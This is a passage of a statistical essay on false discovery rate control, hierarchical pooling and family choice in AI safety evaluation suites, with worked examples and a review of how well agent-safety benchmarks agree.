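The number k cancels, so each of the m₀ true nulls contributes q/m, which gives Wang's formula of q·m₀/m. In the ten-test suite with q = 0.05, each behaviour on which the model is acceptable adds half a percentage point to the total. The calculation doesn't use the subject of the test or the evaluator's expectations. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) accordingly states the guarantee for a fixed, unknown set of true nulls and assigns no probabilities to which hypotheses are in it.

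*A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) discusses an experiment in which the observations are exchangeable but the hypotheses are not. Researchers compared fresh samples with samples stored for eight weeks and tested whether storage had changed the relative abundance of each of 1,147 bacterial species. The controlled conditions justify permutation p-values, which come from reshuffling the labels "fresh" and "stored". But the species have complex family and ecological relationships, so it is implausible that the hypotheses are exchangeable or that the p-values are independent. Of these two problems, only the dependence could affect BH's guarantee.

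A developer may have spent months training a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions and hardly looked at sycophancy, so in a safety suite that covers both, the sycophancy test is more likely to reveal a flaw. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate, but it treats the two tests alike, so it can't use the evaluator's knowledge to find more flaws.

### The probability that a particular discovery is false

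Suppose someone asks how likely it is that test 4, the weakest of the four discoveries in the running example, is a false alarm. An answer requires a model of how often null hypotheses are true and how p-values behave when they are false. The standard choice is the two-groups model, which Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, uses to analyse large collections of tests. In this model, each null hypothesis is true with the same probability π₀. P-values have density f₀ if the null hypothesis is true and f₁ if it is false, so their overall density is

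f(t) = π₀·f₀(t) + (1 − π₀)·f₁(t)

Because all tests share π₀, f₀ and f₁, the hypotheses are exchangeable. With F₀ and F for the cumulative versions of f₀ and f, the model gives two error probabilities:

- Bayesian FDR: Fdr(t) = P(null true | p-value ≤ t) = π₀·F₀(t) / F(t)
- Local FDR: fdr(t) = P(null true | p-value = t) = π₀·f₀(t) / f(t)

The Bayesian FDR, which *fdrSAFE* (2024) calls the tail-end rate, covers every result at least as extreme as t, while the local FDR covers only results at t.

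Efron shows that BH can be read as an estimate of the Bayesian FDR. BH sets π₀ to 1, uses F₀(t) = t, and replaces F(t) with the observed share of p-values at or below t. For test 4, the estimate is 10 × 0.019 / 4 = 0.0475, which is within the limit of 0.05. For test 5, it is 10 × 0.030 / 5 = 0.06, which is above the limit. The 0.0475 is also test 4's q-value, the lowest q at which BH would count that test as a discovery.

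The figure 0.0475 is an average that includes the much stronger results above test 4, so it is not the probability that test 4 itself is a false alarm. Suppose that π₀ is one half and that a real flaw produces a p-value at or below t with probability t^0.2. The two error probabilities are then as follows.

| P-value | Bayesian FDR | Local FDR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (test 1) | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0.019 (test 4) | 4% | 17% |

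Under these assumptions, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.019 comes from an acceptable behaviour about one time in six, although only 4% of all results at or below 0.019 do. Xiang and colleagues tested the same mistake, reading a q-value as the chance that a particular discovery is false, in 10,000 simulations. Each simulation had 3,000 tests, including 150 with a real effect that shifted the average z-score from 0 to 2. The mistake made discoveries look systematically more reliable than they were. Their settings imply that results with a z-score of exactly 3 are false 26% of the time, against 14% for all results of 3 or more.

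The local FDR also supports decisions about single tests. If a false discovery is λ times as bad as a miss, the best rule that judges each result separately is to report a discovery when the local FDR is at most 1/(1 + λ). For example, if missing a flaw is four times as bad as a false alarm, λ is 1/4 and the evaluator should report any test whose local FDR is at most 80%. Test 4 qualifies easily. If a discovery instead means clearing a model as safe, and a wrong clearance is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the limit falls to 5%.

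### When some tests are likelier to find flaws

The 17% for test 4 applies only if we know nothing about the test except its p-value. Suppose the suite's tests come from a large collection, half of which test heavily trained refusals and half neglected behaviours. The model is acceptable on 90% of the refusal tests and 10% of the neglected-behaviour tests. Over the whole collection, π₀ is still one half, and a p-value of 0.019 still has a local FDR of 17%. But the probability that test 4 is a false alarm is 65% if it is a refusal test and 2% if it covers a neglected behaviour.

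The hypotheses here are exchangeable within each class but not between classes. An evaluator who knows a test's class should use that class's values of π₀, f₀ and f₁, and Efron gives a theorem that converts the combined rate into the rate for one class. Estimating these values takes a lot of data, though, and Efron warns that a class with fewer than a few hundred cases may be too small for a fully separate analysis. A suite of ten tests can't provide enough data, so any error probability for a single test depends mostly on assumptions that the evaluator has to state.

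Xiang and colleagues show how to define a local FDR without giving any hypothesis a prior probability. They divide the summed densities of the true nulls at t by the summed densities of all tests at t. This ratio is the probability that the null hypothesis is true for whichever test produced a result of t. It removes the need to assume exchangeable hypotheses, but it describes the collection of tests rather than any particular one. They note that it suits only an analyst who doesn't know or care which test produced the result, and that anyone with more information may prefer a smaller reference class. It therefore doesn't suit a journalist asking about test 4 specifically.

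### Partial pooling and HiBayES

Hierarchical models use exchangeability to improve the estimates themselves. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2008) describes partial pooling as a compromise between estimating each group separately and giving all groups the same estimate. The model assumes that the true effects come from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, moving less certain estimates further.

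Their example is a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Separate tests found a significant effect at seven sites, and Bonferroni's correction reduced that to four by widening the intervals. The hierarchical model instead moves the estimates closer together. They argue that the model makes a separate correction unnecessary, partly because an effect of exactly zero is rarely believable. That reason is weaker for safety tests, whose null hypotheses usually cover a range, such as every unsafe-answer rate up to 2%.

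The eight sites could plausibly share a common distribution because their programmes and children were similar by design. Safety suites are designed to cover different harms, so pooling their results can hide a problem. Suppose the other tests suggest that unsafe-answer rates cluster around 2%, and that this information carries the same weight as 100 extra prompts with two unsafe answers. Test 2, with 7 unsafe answers out of 100, then has an estimated rate of 9/200, or 4.5%. A test with 3 unsafe answers out of 15 has an estimated rate of 5/115, or 4.3%, although its observed rate is 20%. The lower figure is probably more accurate if that small test covers an ordinary kind of harm, but it hides most of the flaw if the test covers a harm that the developer overlooked.

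The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built software for such analyses. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) treat answers as nested within questions, subdomains, domains and models. They argue that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed because one statistical model estimates all the parameters together. But the protection against false positives comes from pulling the estimates toward each other. This pull is strong when results are similar or data are scarce, and weak when results vary widely and each test has plenty of data.

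The HiBayES paper compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four coding and reasoning benchmarks, using plenty of data. GPT-4o did significantly better in ordinary t-tests on DS-1000, a coding benchmark with 1,000 questions, and on BoolQ, a reasoning benchmark with 3,270. HiBayES led to the same conclusions. Its 95% intervals for the share of correct answers on DS-1000 were 47–53% for GPT-4o and 34–40% for Claude, and on BoolQ they were 80–83% and 75–78%. The AI Security Institute's web summary, *HiBayES*, reports no meaningful differences where the t-tests found significant ones, which doesn't fit these intervals. The paper's three applications all use real models whose true abilities are unknown, so they can't show how many false discoveries the method makes.

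With less data, the results depend more on the assumed spread between groups. In the paper's examples with coding and reasoning benchmarks, the prior for that spread puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. For a suite with an average unsafe-answer rate of 2%, a spread of 0.2 would place about two-thirds of the categories between 1.6% and 2.4%. Claude scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a much larger difference than this prior makes likely, but the benchmarks were large enough to easily outweigh it. Fifteen prompts about a neglected harm might not be enough to do so. An evaluator who uses these settings for a small safety suite would be assuming that unsafe-answer rates are nearly the same across harms.

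The HiBayES rule for equivalence is also risky for safety claims. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A model tested on only 20 prompts has a wide interval, which can easily contain the narrow interval of a thoroughly tested model. The two would then count as equivalent because of a lack of data. Fixing an equivalence margin in advance would prevent this mistake.

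The method has clearer advantages for repeated runs. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, models tended to pass all their attempts at a task or fail all of them, and the version of HiBayES that gave each task its own success rate fitted the data better than one that did not. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* also reports that hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. This stability does not show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also makes estimates stable.

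Some evaluators already use pooling to settle individual verdicts. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares full evaluations of 2,000 trials with versions that end early, to check whether stopping early changes the conclusions. It combines results from different settings in a hierarchical model, partly to resolve verdicts that a setting's own data left undecided. Those verdicts then depend largely on data from the other settings, which is reasonable only if the settings are exchangeable.

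### P-values that are valid only on average

A suite's p-values may be too small for some tests and too large for others. A single judge model might be too strict about violent content and too lenient about fraud, for example, with errors that cancel out across the suite. Barber and Samworth study such compound p-values, which satisfy

Σ P(pᵢ ≤ t) ≤ m·t for every threshold t

where the sum covers the true nulls. Ordinary validity limits each probability in the sum to t, but the compound condition limits only their total.

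Applying BH to compound p-values as if they were ordinary ones weakens its guarantee. The table shows the bounds for q = 0.05. The upper bound for positively correlated tests comes from *False Discovery Rate Adjustments for Average Significance Level Controlling Tests* (Armstrong, 2022) and holds under any form of dependence.

| Situation | FDR is at most | FDR can reach at least |
|---|---|---|
| Independent p-values | 9.65% | 5.8% (with 30 or more tests) |
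| Independent, all nulls true | 5.5% | 5.06% |
| Positively correlated, 10 tests | 14.6% | 5.5% |
| Positively correlated, 405 tests | 32.9% | 12.3% |

With ordinary p-values, the bound would be 5% in every row. With compound p-values, the bound is less than twice that if the tests are independent, but under positive correlation the worst-case FDR grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Armstrong shows that BH still controls the FDR in the limit of very many weakly correlated tests, but this result is of little use for a suite of ten tests.

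Armstrong's proof introduces exchangeability by randomly shuffling the p-values of the true nulls, so that each of these tests is equally likely to receive any of them. After a simple rescaling, each test has a valid p-value. The shuffle doesn't change BH's false discovery proportion, because BH doesn't use the tests' labels. But the shuffled p-values aren't independent, because a test that receives an unreliable p-value leaves fewer unreliable ones for the rest. Only procedures that work under any dependence, such as the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, keep their full guarantee.

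An evaluator who wants to keep the 5% limit therefore has to accept fewer discoveries. If the p-values are independent, running BH at 0.05/1.93, or about 0.026, is enough. In the ten-test suite, that leaves two discoveries, tests 1 and 2, instead of four. Without independence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction leaves only test 1, as before.

A suite can also meet its FDR limit when some tests produce far more false discoveries than others. Suppose all ten null hypotheses are true and the p-values are independent. For five tests, the p-values fall below each BH threshold 1.5 times as often as they should, and for the other five, half as often as they should. By the same argument as for ordinary p-values, each of the first five contributes 0.75 percentage points to the FDR and each of the others 0.25. The total is 5%, but a false discovery is three times as likely to come from the first group.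 If those five tests all concern violence, the suite meets its limit, but over repeated use most of its false discoveries will wrongly attribute violent behaviour to acceptable models.

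## When can different kinds of safety test share one false discovery rate?

A suite can meet its FDR limit while one kind of test, such as the violence tests above, produces most of the false discoveries. This can happen even if every p-value is valid, because real flaws may be common in one kind of test and rare in another.

Suppose a suite has 100 tests in each of two classes. Class A covers behaviours the developer neglected, and the model has real flaws on 50 of its tests. Class B covers heavily trained refusals, and the model has real flaws on only 2. The evaluator rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most 0.01. Each test with a real flaw has an 80% chance of meeting that threshold, and each test without one has a 1% chance.

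| | Real flaws found | False discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 40 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Class B | 1.6 | 0.98 | 38% |
| Both | 41.6 | 1.48 | 3.4% |

The false shares are ratios of expected counts. The FDR, which averages the false share over repetitions, is about 31% for class B. On the 200 pooled tests, BH at q = 0.05 would use a threshold close to 0.01. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report an FDR below 5% and still publish a list of refusal failures in which about a third are false.

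### Efron's theorem

Efron calls it "a dangerous assumption" that one analysis should cover all the tests at hand. His theorem converts a pooled rate into the rate for one class, which shows how much pooling distorts that rate. It extends the two-groups model by letting each class have its own share of true nulls and its own distributions. Let fdr(z) be the local FDR over all tests with result z, and fdr_A(z) the local FDR for class A alone.

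1. By definition, fdr_A(z) = P(null true | A, z).
2. This equals P(null true and A | z) / P(A | z).
3. The numerator equals P(null true | z) × P(A | z, null true), and the first of these factors is fdr(z).

Therefore

fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) · P(A | z, null true) / P(A | z)

The ratio is the class's share of the true nulls at z divided by its share of all tests at z. If the two shares are equal, the pooled rate is correct for the class. The same formula applies to all results beyond a threshold. In the example, class B has 98 of the 148 true nulls, so it produces 66% of the false discoveries but only 6% of all discoveries. The ratio is about 11, so the false discovery rate for class B is 38%, compared with the pooled rate of 3.4%.

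Pooling can also hide real effects. One study compared 10,100 genes between normal cells and cells with a mutation in the gene p53. A pooled analysis at q = 0.1 yielded one discovery. Efron then looked at 40 genes that p53 was already known to activate. These made up a much larger share of the high results than of the ordinary ones. After he used the theorem to adjust for this, six of the 40 had a local FDR below 10%.

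The same comparison tests whether pooling is safe. If a class's share of the tests stays constant as the results become more extreme, the pooled rate is appropriate for that class. For the p53 genes, the share rose steeply, with a p-value of about 0.000006.

### The brain scans

Efron's main example uses brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without. At each of 15,443 locations, a z-score measures the difference between the two groups. When he ran BH at q = 0.1 on all locations together, he got 198 discoveries, 9 of them in the back half of the brain. When he ran it on each half separately, the front had 281 discoveries, 92 more than in the pooled analysis. The back had none, so its own data didn't support the nine discoveries from the pooled analysis.

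The 281 may not be the right answer, because both analyses assumed that z-scores at locations with no difference are centred on zero. The bulk of the back-half scores lay about 0.35 lower than the bulk of the front-half scores. When Efron instead estimated each half's null distribution from the data, the ratio in his theorem was about 0.94 for high scores in the front half, so the separate and pooled rates for those scores nearly agreed.

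Most of the 198 discoveries lay in a region where even the ordinary z-scores were high. Efron analysed a strip of 1,956 locations there, using the strip's own null distribution, and made no discoveries. The upward shift in scores might come from the scanner or from a general difference between the two groups of children. In either case, the highest scores in the strip are unremarkable compared with their neighbours.

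A safety suite can have the same problem if its judge model is stricter on one topic. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers about fraud and none about violence. Giving fraud its own family won't help, because BH will still compare the fraud results with the wrong baseline. A separate family may even produce more false discoveries, because it would be full of low p-values. The evaluator has to correct the judge's errors before deciding which tests to pool.

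### What splitting does to the overall rate

Splitting a family of tests weakens a Bonferroni correction. If an evaluator divides 100 tests into two families of 50 and uses α/50 in each, the chance of at least one false discovery across all 100 roughly doubles. Efron argues that false discovery rates are less affected by splitting. The false share of a combined list is a weighted average of the false shares in the separate lists, so if each class has a Bayesian FDR of q, the combined list does too.

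For the ordinary FDR, he shows by an approximate argument that separate analyses keep the combined rate at or just below q when the classes are large. His simulations of BH match this result, but he had no exact proof for finite samples. He notes that the result fails when the expected number of discoveries is very small.

Controlling the FDR separately in each family can leave it much higher in the combined list. Suppose ten families contain one test each, the tests are independent, and all ten null hypotheses are true. A threshold of 0.05 for each test gives each family an FDR of 5%, but this is the same as testing without correction. The combined list has at least one entry about 40% of the time, and every entry is a false discovery, so its FDR is about 40%.

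If K families of tests are each run at FDR level q, the combined list has an FDR of at most K·q, because its share of false discoveries can't exceed the sum of the shares in the separate lists. An evaluator who wants separate lists and a 5% guarantee for the whole suite can run each family at 0.05/K.

In a small suite, how the tests are divided into families also determines which flaws are detected. Suppose tests 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the running example cover neglected behaviours and the other five cover trained refusals. Applying BH at 0.05 within each family gives thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Tests 1, 2, 3 and 5 are discoveries in the first family, and the second family has none. Test 5, with a p-value of 0.030, is now a discovery, and test 4, with 0.019, no longer is. Other ways of dividing the ten tests into two groups of five give three or five discoveries, so the evaluator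 has to choose the division before seeing the results.

Small classes also give poor estimates. Efron shows that the relative error of an estimated FDR is at most about 1/√e, where e is the expected number of results beyond the threshold. To keep the error to about 30%, a class needs ten such results. If 1% of results lie beyond the threshold, the class needs about 1,000 tests, more than twice the 405 verdicts in HELM Safety. It needs fewer when flaws are common. In the two-class example, e is 40.5 for class A and 2.6 for class B, so the error is up to 16% for A and 62% for B.

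He describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Pooling uses more data but may give "a good estimate of the wrong quantity", while splitting estimates the right quantity from less data. His theorem lets an evaluator combine the two by estimating the pooled rate from all the tests and multiplying it by an estimate of the ratio for the class. In a simulation with 5,000 tests and a class of about 50, the resulting estimate for the class was 1.6 times as variable as the pooled one on a log scale, compared with about 10 times for an estimate from the class's data alone. The method assumes that true nulls behave alike in all classes, and it still needs a large pool.

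### Weighted and grouped versions of BH

Weighted BH keeps all the tests in one family but favours some over others. Before seeing the data, the evaluator gives each test a weight, with the weights averaging 1. The evaluator then divides each p-value by its weight and runs BH on the results. With independent p-values, a true null with weight w contributes at most w·q/m to the FDR instead of q/m. Since the weights add up to m, the total is still at most q.

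In the running example, suppose the evaluator gives the five tests of neglected behaviours a weight of 1.6 and the five refusal tests a weight of 0.4. Test 5's p-value of 0.030 becomes 0.019, which ranks fourth and is below its threshold of 0.020. Test 4's p-value of 0.019 becomes 0.048, which is too high. The discoveries are tests 1, 2, 3 and 5, the same as with two families at 0.05, but the 5% limit covers the whole suite. Two families at 0.025 would give the same guarantee but only three discoveries. The guarantee holds even if the weights are badly chosen, but the evaluator will miss more flaws.

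Grouped BH sets the weights from the share of true nulls in each class, which the evaluator usually has to estimate from the data. Cai and Sun (2017), in *Large-Scale Global and Simultaneous Inference*, describe a method that computes a local FDR for each test using its own class's distributions, then ranks all the tests together. It rejects tests in order, starting with the lowest local FDR, for as long as the average local FDR of the rejected tests stays at or below q. They report that this method finds the most real effects when there are very many tests, and that using the same q in every class can be inefficient.

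The next table shows the results of the four methods at q = 0.05 for the two-class example, assuming that test results follow a normal distribution and that the evaluator knows the true shares. The figures are for a much larger suite with the same proportions, so they are approximate for 100 tests per class.

| Method | Flaws found in A | Flaws found in B | False share in A | False share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
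| Pooled BH | 81% | 81% | 1.3% | 40% |
| Separate BH | 88% | 44% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Grouped BH | 93% | 53% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Class-specific local FDR | 93% | 60% | 4.8% | 13% |

The last two methods find the most flaws overall, and both keep the false share of the combined list at 5%. But only separate BH keeps the false share below 5% in class B, and it misses more than half of that class's flaws. An evaluator who wants the longest reliable list for the whole suite should choose one of the last two methods, but drawing conclusions about refusals in particular requires a separate family for them and more prompts per test.

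### How two recent papers chose their families

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) treated all 166 tests reported in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* as a single family, because they regard the FDR as a property of the whole set of comparisons that a paper reports. They trained small language models to be less sycophantic by rewarding answers that were more common than the model's own responses had predicted. The paper covers 26 training runs. BH at q = 0.05 rejects 77 of the null hypotheses, all with p-values of at most 0.0228.

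This choice supports a claim about the whole paper, that perhaps four of its 77 improvements are chance results, but it gives less support to claims about one experiment. For example, Mytsyk and colleagues write that all five base models improved significantly on at least two of seven measures from multi-turn conversations. Two of the models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, improved on exactly two. In the pooled family, a p-value of 0.0228 was low enough to be significant. If each model's seven measures had formed a separate family, each of these two models would have needed both p-values to be at most 0.0143. The many improvements elsewhere in the paper made the threshold easier for them to meet.

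One of the 77 discoveries is statistically sound but misleading. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed part of the reward, the model collapsed into giving the same answer to every question. Because that answer never changed under pressure, the model's sycophancy score under one prompt improved by 24 percentage points, while its accuracy under pressure fell by 25. They mark the result as a collapse. No choice of family would have removed it, because FDR control limits chance findings and this improvement in the score was real. All 166 tests could detect only improvements, so the fall in accuracy could not appear as a discovery.

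In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) instead used one family of tests per model configuration. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most worth choosing, and asked models to choose between these versions and other statements. For each ladder, they tested whether a version's position helped to predict the model's choices. They applied BH at 0.05 to the 100 ladders separately for each of 16 configurations, so that the 5% limit would hold for each configuration. About 95% of the ladders passed.

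With so many discoveries, the choice of family hardly matters. One configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 had 85 discoveries, which puts its BH threshold at 0.0425. Pooling all 1,600 tests would raise the threshold to about 0.0475. The p-values came from 200 random reshufflings and so moved in steps of 0.005, so only ladders with a p-value of exactly 0.045 would become discoveries. Efron's argument for splitting works best when every family has dozens of discoveries, as it does here.

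### Does the claim decide the family?

Both papers define their family of tests to fit the claim they make, and some statisticians think the claim should determine the family. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, distinguishes three kinds of claim, which apply to a safety suite with ten tests as follows.

| Claim | What the evaluator must show | Correction |
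|---|---|---|
| The model fails test 4 | Test 4 rejects its null | None |
| The model has a flaw somewhere among the ten | At least one test rejects | Yes, for ten tests |
| The model is safe on all ten | Every safety-claiming test rejects | None |

The third claim needs no correction because making it wrongly requires every test to reject, including those on which the model is unsafe. BH leads to the same result, since it rejects all ten nulls exactly when the largest p-value is at most 0.05. But the claim is hard to prove. If the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of demonstrating safety on a safe model, all ten will succeed only 11% of the time. For all ten to succeed 80% of the time, each test must succeed about 98% of the time.

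The first claim is the controversial one. Rubin argues that a test of one null hypothesis has one chance to reject it wrongly, however many other tests the evaluator ran. He compares this to testing 20 athletes for drugs. If one athlete tests positive, the other 19 tests don't change how accurate that athlete's test was. In his view, applying the group's error rate to one member is a fallacy of division.

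The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose position Rubin describes, disagrees. She holds that the strength of the evidence depends on the whole procedure, including the search. If someone runs 20 tests at the 0.05 level when every null hypothesis is true, and reports any significant result, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. This procedure does little to rule out chance, even if the reported test alone has a 5% error rate.

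The two sides are answering different questions. The accuracy of an athlete's test doesn't depend on the other athletes, but the share of positive results that are false does. If all 20 athletes are clean, every positive result is false. A reader of a safety report usually wants to know how many of the listed flaws are real, and they can't work that out from a 5% error rate for each test. Rubin says his argument doesn't concern false discovery rates. He also accepts that leaving out null results can bias broader conclusions, for instance if someone tests 20 colours of jelly bean, finds a link to acne only for green ones, and concludes that jelly beans cause acne.

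His argument is therefore a good reason not to correct a single test that the evaluator singled out beforehand, such as one required by a release policy, but it is no reason to leave a list of discoveries uncorrected.

In *(When) should you adjust inferences for multiple hypothesis testing?*, the economists Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2022) model a researcher who pays for a study and benefits from positive findings. If a study costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, the researcher can profit from testing many useless ones, and a correction as strict as Bonferroni's removes that incentive. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of tests, no correction is needed. They found that the costs of field experiments proposed to J-PAL, a research network on poverty, lay between these two extremes.

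Adding another benchmark to an automated suite often costs very little, and in this model a low cost per test justifies a stricter correction. The argument fits safety-claiming nulls best, because a developer profits from demonstrating safety as the researcher in the model profits from publishing. It also fits flaw-finding nulls when the evaluator gains from finding flaws, as a paid red team might. The model also assumes that researchers report every test they run.

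When several outcomes inform one decision, Viviano and colleagues recommend combining them into an index and testing it once. If the outcomes are different harms, the weights should reflect how much each harm matters. If they are measures of the same thing, the weights should make the index as precise as possible. Three sycophancy benchmarks that inform one decision about retraining could become a single test if they measure the same thing. If several decision-makers care about different outcomes, one index won't serve them all, and the paper's model implies that the tests should be very conservative.

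### Keeping severe hazards apart

The false discovery rate counts every false discovery equally, so pooling tests makes little sense when some errors are much worse than others. This matters most when rejecting the null means declaring the model safe, because a false discovery then clears an unsafe model. Suppose a suite has 90 tests of mild hazards and 10 tests of severe hazards, such as help with biological weapons. The model is so clearly safe on all the mild hazards that their p-values are practically zero, but it is exactly at the unacceptable limit on all ten severe ones.

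With 90 discoveries certain, pooled BH at 0.05 will clear the model on a severe hazard if the p-value for that hazard is at most 91 × 0.05/100, or 0.0455. If the severe tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly clears the model is 37%. The FDR of the whole suite is only 0.5%, because a wrong clearance would usually be one of 91 discoveries. If the ten severe tests were a separate family at q = 0.05, they would produce a wrong clearance 5% of the time.

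A weighted false discovery rate is a possible alternative to a separate family. Cai and Sun define it as the expected total weight of the false discoveries divided by the expected total weight of all discoveries, where each weight reflects how serious that discovery would be if false. If a wrong clearance on a severe hazard counts 20 times as much as one on a mild hazard, keeping this rate at 5% lowers the threshold for the severe tests to about 0.024. The chance of at least one wrong clearance is then still 21%, because the 90 easy clearances still dilute the rate. A separate family protects better and is easier to explain.

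For flaw-finding nulls, the greater danger is missing a flaw, and testing a separate family at the same q can cause more misses. In the two-class example, moving from pooled to separate BH cut the share of class B's flaws found from 81% to 44%. But a separate family can have its own q, and setting it to 0.4 for class B would bring the threshold back to about 0.01 and find about 80% of the flaws. The evaluator would then have to state that up to two in five entries on that list may be false, which is acceptable if someone will investigate each entry before acting on it.

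### Conditions for pooling

An evaluator can reasonably put different kinds of safety test into one family under the following conditions.

1. All the nulls point the same way. A list that mixes flaws with demonstrations of safety could have an FDR of 5% even if most of the demonstrations were false.
2. The report makes its claim about the whole list. If it will also say that a model fails on fraud or is safe on biological weapons, those tests need their own families.
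3. A false discovery costs roughly the same in every class.
4. The p-values are valid within each class, not just on average. Running the suite on a model that is known to be acceptable can reveal a class with a shifted baseline.
5. The evaluator expects a similar share of real findings in each class, or has set weights in advance to reflect the differences.

If a class fails the second or third condition but is too small to yield more than a few discoveries, Holm's procedure suits it better than a separate BH analysis, because the FDR is not very informative for a list with one or two entries. If only the fifth condition is in doubt, readers can check it when the report gives the number of tests in each class. They multiply that number by the largest p-value on the pooled list of discoveries, then divide by the number of discoveries in the class. In the running example, the largest such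 p-value is 0.019. For the five tests of neglected behaviours, which have three discoveries, the result is 5 × 0.019/3, or about 3%. For the five refusal tests, whose only discovery is test 4, it is 9.5%, nearly twice the suite's reported rate.

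## Do existing safety benchmarks measure things that can be combined?

An evaluator with several benchmarks can average their scores or treat their tests as one family and control the FDR across it. An average, such as HELM Safety's mean of five benchmarks, is meaningful only if the benchmarks measure something in common. Otherwise, a model's rank depends on which benchmarks the evaluator happened to include. Controlling a shared FDR requires valid p-values and a list of flaws worth making a joint claim about. A limit on the expected share of false entries in that list still makes sense when one entry concerns bias and another concerns weapons advice.

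Low agreement between benchmarks therefore invalidates a composite score, but is only a reason for caution about a shared FDR. Suppose an evaluator runs two benchmarks on 100 models and rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most 0.01. As in the earlier two-class example, a real flaw has an 80% chance of producing a p-value that low.

| Real flaws | Model rankings | False share, benchmark 1 | False share, benchmark 2 | Both |
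|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 models on each benchmark, with no overlap | Opposed | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 98 models on benchmark 1, and the worst 2 of them also on benchmark 2 | Identical | under 0.1% | 38% | 1.2% |

Rank agreement doesn't show whether flaws are equally common on both benchmarks. In the first row, the benchmarks rank the models' safety differently, yet the pooled rate is right for both. In the second row, they rank the models identically, but more than a third of benchmark 2's discoveries are false. Low agreement is still a warning, because benchmarks that measure different behaviours are more likely to differ in how common flaws are and in how serious a false discovery is.

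### Agreement among agent-safety benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and ran twelve models on four of them. The four cover three kinds of risk: carrying out harmful requests, obeying instructions an attacker hid in material the agent reads (prompt injection), and breaking rules to reach a goal. Kendall's W, which measures how well the rankings agree, is 1 if all four benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if every model has the same average rank. W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94 for the null hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated.

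Four random rankings give a W of 0.25 on average, so these benchmarks agreed less than unrelated rankings usually do, though not significantly. With k benchmarks, W corresponds to an average rank correlation of (kW − 1)/(k − 1), which is −0.2 here. With twelve models, W has to reach about 0.45, or an average correlation of about 0.26, to be significant at the 0.05 level. The result is evidence against a strong common ranking, but the study could easily have missed a weak one.

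Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one agent-safety score in place of another. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, and 18 have results on three benchmarks. In *R-Judge*, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether they are unsafe. *InjecAgent* tests resistance to prompt injection, and *AgentHarm* measures how much of a harmful task the model completes. The table shows four of the 18 models, and higher scores mean safer. The R-Judge scores are specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe.

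| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models, a different one ranks first on each benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B ranks first on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge specificity and second to last on InjecAgent. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task the model completes, not on whether it refuses, so a small model may look safe because it is bad at the task.

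The study also shows that correlations based on a few models can be misleading. With the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as unrelated rankings would produce. The estimate from all 18 models is still uncertain, because leaving out a single developer's models moved it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

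Benchmarks can agree when they measure the same behaviour. Across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) with scores on a separate set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Both tests measure harmful compliance, so they are the study's best candidates for a common score. Wang and colleagues treat the result as evidence about harmful compliance only.

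Safety benchmarks can also agree because stronger models do better on all of them. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with the knowledge test MMLU. Specificity, computed from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. A composite of benchmarks that agree because of general ability would mostly measure capability.

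R-Judge's headline metric, F1, can also reward indiscriminate warnings. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so such a model would score 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five can all tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

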